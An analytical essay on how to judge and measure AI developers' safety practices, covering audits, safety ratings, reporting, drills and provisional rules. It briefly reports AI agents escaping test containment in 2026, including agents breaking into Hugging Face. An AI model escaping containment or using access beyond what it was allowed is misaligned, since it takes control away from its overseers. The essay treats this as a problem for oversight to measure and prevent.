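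Some people also think the usual standard of proof doesn't suit organizations. According to AHRQ's *The science of improvement* (2015), the health-care reformer Donald Berwick argued that randomized trials are less useful for judging improvements in systems as complex as hospitals. That may be true of a programme that changes many things at once. But OSHA was able to choose workplaces for inspection by lottery, so anyone who says a practice can't be tested should explain why.

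### Reasons to wait

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made a well-known case for evidence-based AI policy in 2024. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". This leaves room for measures that commit a government to very little. Bommasani's group also called for a register, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in these. The two groups seem to disagree more about how soon to compel companies to provide information than about what information people need.

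Medicine gives a good reason for caution about practices that merely sound sensible. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 1,644 trials of treatments and procedures that doctors were already using. In 396 of these, about a quarter, the established practice was no better than an older or lesser one. For example, national guidelines recommended tight stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were about as common with the stockings (10%) as without them (10.5%), but other adverse events were more common with them (5% compared with 1%).

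The true failure rate of established medical practices could be lower than a quarter, since researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt. It could also be higher, because some of the other trials were inconclusive. Either way, many of these practices had a plausible mechanism and the support of experts, which is about all that most organizational practices at AI developers have.

An appeal to precaution doesn't settle whether to adopt an unproven safety practice, because safety measures carry risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any step that might cause serious harm. Acting and not acting may both cause serious harm, so the principle can forbid both. Sunstein does accept special precautions against catastrophes, as long as people consider the downsides of those precautions.

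The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer largely through trial and error, and that trying to prevent every mistake uses up resources they need to cope with surprises. His argument works only if people survive their mistakes, so it is a poor guide to releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe. It applies better to choosing safety practices, since a company can usually drop one that turns out badly.

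### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and someone proposes a new safety practice. The table gives invented probabilities for what the practice might do.

| Effect of the practice | Probability | Yearly risk | Expected change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works and cuts the risk by a fifth | 30% | 0.8% | −0.06 |
| It creates false assurance and raises the risk by a tenth | 20% | 1.1% | +0.02 |
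| It does nothing | 50% | 1% | 0 |

On average, the practice lowers the risk from 1% to 0.96%. On these figures, it is worth adopting even though it will probably achieve nothing or do harm, so a lack of proof is not enough reason to reject a practice.

False assurance is a cost because it changes what people do. If managers feel safer and release eleven equally dangerous models instead of ten, the risk rises by about a tenth. To find out how likely false assurance has to be before the practice stops being worthwhile, call its probability *q* and set the expected loss equal to the expected gain:

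*q* × 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.2

This gives *q* = 0.6, so there is no net gain once the chance of false assurance reaches 60%. The threshold depends on the other assumptions. If false assurance raised the risk by a fifth instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall to 30%. If the practice had only a 5% chance of working, its expected gain would be 0.01 points, less than the original expected loss of 0.02 points.

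Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real practice at an AI developer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper about climate policy, describes methods for deep uncertainty, where people can't settle on one set of probabilities. Under the max-min method, a decision-maker chooses the option with the least bad worst case. In the example, that means rejecting the practice, because the risk could reach 1.1% with it but stays at 1% without it. According to the paper, this method is often too conservative.

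The min-max regret method compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. Adopting the practice could add at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, while rejecting it could mean missing a reduction of 0.2 points, so the method favours adoption. It would do so even if false assurance were almost certain, because it doesn't account for how likely each outcome is.

Robert Lempert, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues developed a more useful approach, which is to look for options that do acceptably well under many forecasts rather than the best option under one. They also look for the assumptions under which a plan fails, so that they can change the plan. For a safety practice, this means asking what would make false assurance likely and how to prevent it, before arguing about whether its probability is 20% or 60%.

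### What the calculation leaves out

This comparison of risks leaves out cost. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage (another invented figure), lowering its yearly probability by 0.04 percentage points would be worth $400 million a year. Few organizational practices cost that much. But if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, the same reasoning can justify almost anything, including several practices that compete for the same staff.

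The work a new practice displaces therefore often matters more than its price. AHRQ's *Safe but sound* (2011), which summarizes a debate about patient safety, separates common-sense practices from those with high opportunity costs, since a hospital may have to choose one practice at the expense of another. Suppose the practice in the example needs 20 experienced staff whose model testing would otherwise reduce the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points. Moving them to the new practice would then raise the overall risk by 0.01 percentage points, even though the practice looks beneficial on its own.

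How easily people can reverse the decision also matters. A company can cancel a training course in a week, but a law requiring every developer to hire auditors creates an industry with a reason to defend the law, whether or not the audits work.

A practice may also be worth trying for what people would learn from it. In the earlier case, the chance of false assurance is 60% and the expected gain is zero. Suppose the company learns from a review after two years what the practice does, and keeps it only if it works. The expected gain is still zero for the first two years, but then rises to 0.06 percentage points a year, because the company has dropped the practice in every case where it does harm. Over ten years, the total expected gain is nearly half a percentage point. If the company could never learn whether the practice worked, the expected gain would stay at zero.

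A real review would sometimes reach the wrong answer, especially since reviewers couldn't measure the risk of catastrophe directly. Practices that produce evidence about their effects still have an advantage over those that don't.

### Applying this to four practices

An AI company could give a safety team the authority to stop a release. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch could object but couldn't prevent it, so this authority would plausibly matter sometimes. The team need not be large, and the main drawback is delay. The company could withdraw the authority quickly if it worked badly, but executives could also withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

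The main danger is that everyone else stops worrying about safety because it has become the safety team's job. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes making a named person responsible for each risk and giving a separate audit function enough independence to challenge decisions. A developer could combine these ideas by requiring the manager who wants a release to justify it in writing, even if the safety team has no objection. The developer should also record the team's objections and the outcome of each. Only such records could show whether a team that never stops anything is timid or had nothing to stop. With those conditions, the practice is worth adopting now.

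**Protected no-fault reporting** has the best case of the four practices. It costs little, displaces little other work and is designed to produce information. The protection has to cover written reports, or lawyers will keep advising staff not to put anything in writing. It shouldn't excuse deliberate sabotage.

Managers could still wrongly take a small number of reports to mean that little is going wrong. Regulators can reduce this danger by never rewarding a company for a low count. They should also make the protection permanent for reports already made, because staff won't admit mistakes if it could expire.

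Outside auditors can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publish, but few people know how to test the most capable models, and compulsory audits could take them away from research on better tests. Audits also carry a higher risk of false assurance than a reporting channel does, because an audit may end in a public verdict that customers and politicians take as proof of safety.

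The rules should therefore require auditors to publish what they examined, how much access they had and what they found, without an overall pass mark. Casper and colleagues propose that audit reports cover access, methods and findings. Navaie likewise proposes rules for safety research that make claims checkable but don't certify any AI system as safe. Such audits are worth requiring now for computer security and record-keeping, where auditors have standards to apply. Audits of a model's hidden abilities are closer to experiments, and regulators should describe them that way.

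**Required culture programmes** have the weakest case. They take time from staff throughout the company and produce little information about their effects. The hospital studies with comparison groups found no clear reduction in serious safety events. *Burnout and patient safety*, a review of another area with mixed evidence, warns that acting on such evidence can misdirect resources and make individuals responsible for problems in the system. A course that tells engineers to speak up could do this at a company that rewards their managers for meeting launch dates.

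Developers may still want to run these programmes, and some may benefit. But a regulator has little reason to make them compulsory until at least one developer has tried a programme in some teams and compared those teams with others that did not use it.

### Who should have to prove what

A developer who claims that a model is safe should bear most of the burden of proof. Navaie argues that the burden is "sharply asymmetric" because some possible harms would be irreversible. Campos and colleagues would have developers pause development if their safeguards don't reach the level required for a model's abilities. They would also let developers ignore a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model.

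How much evidence a safety practice needs should depend on how it will be used. A regulator that adds a cheap, reversible practice to a developer's existing safeguards should need only a plausible mechanism and a reason to think the practice isn't very likely to create false assurance. A developer that cites the same practice as a reason to release a more dangerous model, or to drop another safeguard, should have to show that it works. Otherwise, the developer could use an untested reporting channel to justify a release it would have postponed without the channel.

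This would prevent some false assurance, because developers would get no extra freedom for adopting an untested practice. It wouldn't prevent all of it, since managers may feel safer regardless of what the rules allow them to claim.

The distinction also affects how much weight to give precedent. Campos and colleagues describe risk management practices in other industries as "tried and tested", but those industries have properly tested few of the many practices they have tried. Long use elsewhere is a fair reason to try a practice, but it isn't enough to justify taking more risk because of it.

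A substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing some kind of model, needs more evidence than a reporting requirement because a mistaken ban does much more harm. But the standard shouldn't be so high that only a catastrophe would provide enough evidence. Where the harm would be irreversible, a regulator may have to act on evidence from tests and near misses, even if that evidence would be too weak to justify banning an ordinary product.

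### Rules with a review date

A regulator that has only weak evidence for a rule can make the rule provisional. It might require outside audits for three years, for example, and state at the start what problems it expects auditors to find, what information developers must provide, and which results would lead it to change or end the rule. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder for supporters to call whatever happens a success, or for opponents to demand a new kind of proof once the results are in.

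It matters what happens to the rule if nobody completes the review. If the rule lapses automatically, developers that dislike it can withhold information and wait. If it continues automatically, a regulator that likes the rule has no reason to examine it. One solution is to let the rule continue if developers failed to supply the necessary information, and lapse if they supplied it but the regulator didn't do the review. Each side would then lose something by obstructing the review.

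The review date has to be a compromise, because after six months there may be too few releases to learn from, and after five years the models reviewed may no longer be in use. The review should cover reluctant companies as well as enthusiastic ones. AHRQ reports that some patient safety practices worked in research settings but failed when hospitals adopted them more widely, and that others had unintended consequences.

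Provisional rules also have drawbacks. Companies may invest less in a practice that could soon stop being required, and lobbyists have a fixed date on which to campaign against it. These are good reasons to make some protections permanent, such as the ban on punishing people who report dangers.

### An excuse for inaction and for ritual

Companies can use the lack of evidence for a safety practice as an excuse to refuse it. They can also use it as an excuse to adopt the practice without ever checking its effects, since everyone agrees that proof is hard to get.

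Industries have often used the first excuse. Casper and colleagues recount that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and they describe similar delaying tactics over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. These cases show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but we can't use them to judge how often the demand is mistaken, because the danger turned out to be real in all of them.

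The second excuse leads to the empty rituals that Kroll and colleagues warn about. A developer could hold safety meetings, file reports and commission audits for years without finding out whether any of these made a dangerous release less likely.

Both excuses become harder to use if anyone who relies on the lack of evidence has to help produce that evidence. If a developer rejects outside audits as unproven, it should propose a fair test of them and provide the data. A developer that adopts audits should publish enough for others to judge whether they find real faults, and say what result would make it stop using them. Companies could turn the tests into another ritual by running repeated inconclusive pilots, so each test needs a date by which the regulator will decide with whatever evidence it has.

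## Measuring whether AI developers' safety practices work

Testing whether a safety practice works requires measuring an outcome. But so far, outsiders have mostly assessed what AI developers write about their practices, because they can rarely see what happens inside the companies.

### Grades for written promises

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy describing how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and up to 100% for a detailed, firm commitment. Phrases like "may consider" earn less. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

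Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. xAI scored 50% for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

Companies get credit in these scores for making promises, even if they don't keep them. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which usually summarizes a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. A company can also score well for having danger thresholds that are too high to flag any model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, but only if a framework's quality is related to risk.

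Their criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. A high score therefore means a company has promised to do roughly what those industries do. Treating the score as evidence that those practices work would be circular.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover documents as well as models' results on safety benchmarks and companies' responses to serious incidents. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute couldn't verify what companies told it, and four of them didn't answer its questionnaire. The institute also warns that the index may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on what outsiders can document.

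Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary, and the panel and the indicators had both changed slightly since the previous edition.

The two ratings sometimes give very different impressions of the same company. The institute's experts gave xAI a failing grade on governance, and the index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues had earlier given xAI's framework 75% for encouraging employees to speak up. The company may have changed in the months between, but it could also have had a good policy on paper and hardly anyone to carry it out.

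Neither rating comes with evidence that companies with higher scores have fewer accidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the three companies that disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from tests, ranked first, second and fourth in the index. Companies that test and publish more will also have more escapes to disclose, so this pattern doesn't show that good grades cause escapes, and a low number of disclosed incidents can't confirm that a company deserves its grade. With nine companies, the correlation between grades and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant.

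### What auditors could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to a developer's staff and confidential information, including its training processes and governance records. The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Casper and Bommasani, who had disagreed over evidence-based AI policy, both contributed to the proposal.

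Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

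An audit would be a big improvement on reading published policies, because the auditor could check whether the promised safety drills took place. But it would still mostly measure whether a company follows its practices. Finding out whether the drills reduce accidents requires comparing what happens with and without them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to update their standards using real-world outcomes, which would have to come from such comparisons.

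### Too few catastrophes to count

Suppose that catastrophes happen at a rate of 1 per 100 developer-years, and that a safety practice halves this. To detect the difference, researchers would compare developers that use the practice with developers that don't. If *a* and *b* are the yearly rates in the two groups, the number of developer-years needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (√*a* − √*b*)²)

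The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.005, the formula gives about 4,600 developer-years in each group. Ten developers, five in each group, would need more than 900 years. They would have about 69 catastrophes in that time, which would make the study intolerable even if its length were not a problem.

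Suppose researchers count near misses instead, and these fall from 5 to 2.5 per developer-year. The same formula gives about 9 developer-years in each group, and ten developers could complete both groups in under two years.

This works only if the near misses are independent. If every underlying fault causes four near misses at once, the study needs four times as long, or about 37 developer-years in each group. If some developers have more near misses than others regardless of their safety practices, watching the same ten companies for longer won't solve the problem.

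The two groups must also report the same share of their near misses. Suppose staff normally report 40% of near misses, but the practice leads them to report 80%. Developers without the practice report 2 of their 5 near misses a year, and developers with it report 2 of their 2.5. The study finds no difference between the groups, even though the practice has halved the number of near misses.

Even with a perfect count of near misses, researchers would not know whether fewer near misses mean fewer catastrophes. The Texas City refinery had low injury rates before its 2005 explosion. Researchers should therefore count events that could plausibly lead to the harm people fear, such as an agent getting past its containment, rather than every complaint about a model's behaviour.

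### Studies that developers could run

A developer could introduce a new practice team by team, in random order. Suppose 12 teams test AI agents, and every two months three more of them start using a new escalation rule. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the rule. Randomising the order improves on the Veterans Affairs hospital programme, which started with the sites that seemed most ready.

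The design's main weakness is that teams affect one another. Engineers talk and change jobs, and a fault in a shared service can let every team's agents out at once, as happened at OpenAI. These effects would tend to make a useful practice look less effective than it is. The design also cannot test a practice that covers the whole company, such as a safety team's authority to stop releases.

Drills with planted faults can produce results faster. Organizers might add a false entry to a test log or have a harmless program imitate an escaping agent, then measure whether anyone notices and how long the response takes. If teams respond correctly in half of the drills without a safety practice and three-quarters with it, nearly 60 drills in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Stelling and colleagues credited Nvidia with committing to drills that stress-test its emergency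 plans, so the idea wouldn't be new to developers.

Drills can test only for faults that organizers have thought to plant. Unannounced drills can also be dangerous because staff may mistake a real escape for an exercise. Everyone should treat an alarm as real until the organizers confirm otherwise.

Repeated confidential surveys could show whether staff are becoming more willing to report problems. Apart from the doubts about whether such surveys predict accidents, the main difficulty is staff turnover. Suppose that 80 of a developer's 100 employees rate its safety culture 6 out of 7 and the other 20 rate it 2, an average of 5.2. If ten of the unhappy employees resign and their replacements rate it 6, the average rises to 5.6, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should follow the same people over time and survey those who leave.

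Developers could also publish how much testing produced their incident reports, so that outsiders could calculate rates. Changes in how often staff report incidents could still distort these rates, but developers can use drills to estimate the share that staff report. If staff report 16 of 20 planted incidents, they are probably reporting between 56% and 94% of similar real ones. That range is wide, but using it is better than assuming that reporting stays the same.

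### When new laws take effect

New laws might provide a comparison that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. The Future of Life Institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that already apply to AI developers or soon will. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking those frameworks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). EU enforcement was due to start in August 2026.

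The different start dates of these laws are less useful for measuring their effects than they would be if each law applied to different companies. The largest developers do business everywhere these laws apply, so few similar companies remain outside the laws to serve as controls. Developers also prepare for laws in advance, which makes the change at the start date look smaller.

Another problem with the EU's enforcement date is that it fell a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If developers improved their containment that autumn, the incident could be the reason rather than enforcement. The number of reported incidents may also rise even if the number of actual incidents doesn't, because, as CSET notes, the EU code calls for companies to track and report them.

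Researchers could compare kinds of failure instead of companies, as they did when studying ground-proximity warnings in aircraft. If a law requires better containment of AI agents but doesn't address ordinary service outages, a drop in agent escapes relative to outages after it takes effect would be moderate evidence that the law works, provided nothing else affected escapes at the same time. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below the size at which California's duties begin, but there may be only a handful of these.

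### Do safety policies follow findings or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues propose tracking how developers revise their safety policies, which researchers could start doing with public documents alone. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings, and danger thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company respond to its competitors should become more firmly established.

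A first attempt with a few recent changes gives mixed results.

| Change | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework, February to August 2025 | Promised outside tests of safeguards became optional | Little |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Some thresholds became vaguer, and competitors' risks can now help justify a release | Coverage of manipulation |
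| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own | Roadmaps and risk reports became central to the policy |
| OpenAI's incident rules, after July 2026 | Nothing obvious | Staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |

OpenAI's new incident rules fit the learning explanation best, because they came soon after a safety failure and addressed what had gone wrong. However, they cover how to handle alerts and don't change the published framework. Some earlier changes weakened that framework. Its first version included work dedicated to finding new categories of risk, which Stelling and colleagues report was missing from the later version they scored. Future of Life Institute also lists OpenAI among four companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.

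Anthropic's version 3.0 is harder to classify. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The competitor clause has therefore become more important, as Barkett and colleagues would expect under normalization.

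But Anthropic made this change openly and published a long explanation, whereas people who normalize deviance don't notice that they have departed from a standard. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would do little good, or it may be making excuses. Either way, the change looks more like a deliberate response to competition than like learning or drift, so the test needs a third category. The distinction matters because training staff to recognize drift wouldn't prevent a deliberate choice, whereas a rule binding every competitor might.

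Legal advice could be a fourth explanation. When a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may", even if the company's practices stay the same.

The timing of a policy revision is also weak evidence of what prompted it. Suppose competitors release 20 important models a year at random times. About 81% of all dates would then fall within 30 days after a release, so most revisions would closely follow one by chance. If important safety findings appear ten times a year, 56% of dates would fall within 30 days after a finding. Nearly half of all revisions would therefore fit both explanations, a competitor's release and a safety finding.

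Some events belong on both lists. For OpenAI, Anthropic's Mythos model was a competitor's move, but it also showed that AI could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.

xAI's thresholds show why researchers need to record the direction of a change as well as its date. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded limits on cyber abilities in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version published in August no longer contained those limits. If xAI knew about the results, its revision followed a safety finding, but it hardly counts as learning.

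In a proper study, researchers would first list the safety findings and competitors' moves without looking at the revisions to companies' safety policies. Other people would then judge whether each revision made the policy stricter or looser, without knowing the company or the date. They would need to agree beforehand how to treat a revision like Google DeepMind's, which covers more kinds of risk but makes vaguer commitments about some of them. The study would need about 30 independent revisions to distinguish a pattern that holds in 75% of them from one that holds in half, but companies often copy one another, so their revisions may not be independent.

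Company records would help date a revision, because lawyers and executives may discuss it for months before the public sees it. An early draft could show that work on the revision began before the competitor's launch it seemed to follow.

Researchers could also predict future revisions. If developers learn from one another, even those whose own agents never escaped should tighten their containment rules after the escapes of July 2026. Loosening those rules after a competitor's next big launch would be evidence against learning. Public anger could also produce tighter rules for a while, so it would be worth checking whether they are still in place after a year without incidents.

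### Access, gaming and payment

Most of these studies need information that only developers have. Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant outside assessors access under individual contracts, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. All 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. A company could allow access and still suppress a result it didn't like, so the contract should guarantee, before anyone knows the results, that they will be published.

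Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a security weakness could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already gives legal protection to confidential information that companies send to the AI Office.

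To compare companies, an independent body could collect incident data and publish only combined rates, which would reduce worries about competitors sharing secrets. These worries are real. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation competition law allows.

Ratings of documents are especially easy to game. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from other companies' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, without changing its practices. It could start with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template that includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

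Auditors can make gaming harder by choosing their own measures and varying the tests. They also need to track measures they have not announced. If a team's response to the usual planted fault improves but its response to a new one doesn't, the team has probably learned the test. Changing the tests makes results harder to compare from year to year. One solution is to keep some tests the same and change the rest.

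Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a separate body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, and ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audit quality.

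Developers could also pay into a common fund, with a regulator choosing the auditors and researchers. Developers would probably try to influence the regulator's choices, but no auditor would depend on a single company for its next contract. The studies need not cost much if regulators already collect the data, as the randomized trial of US workplace inspections showed.
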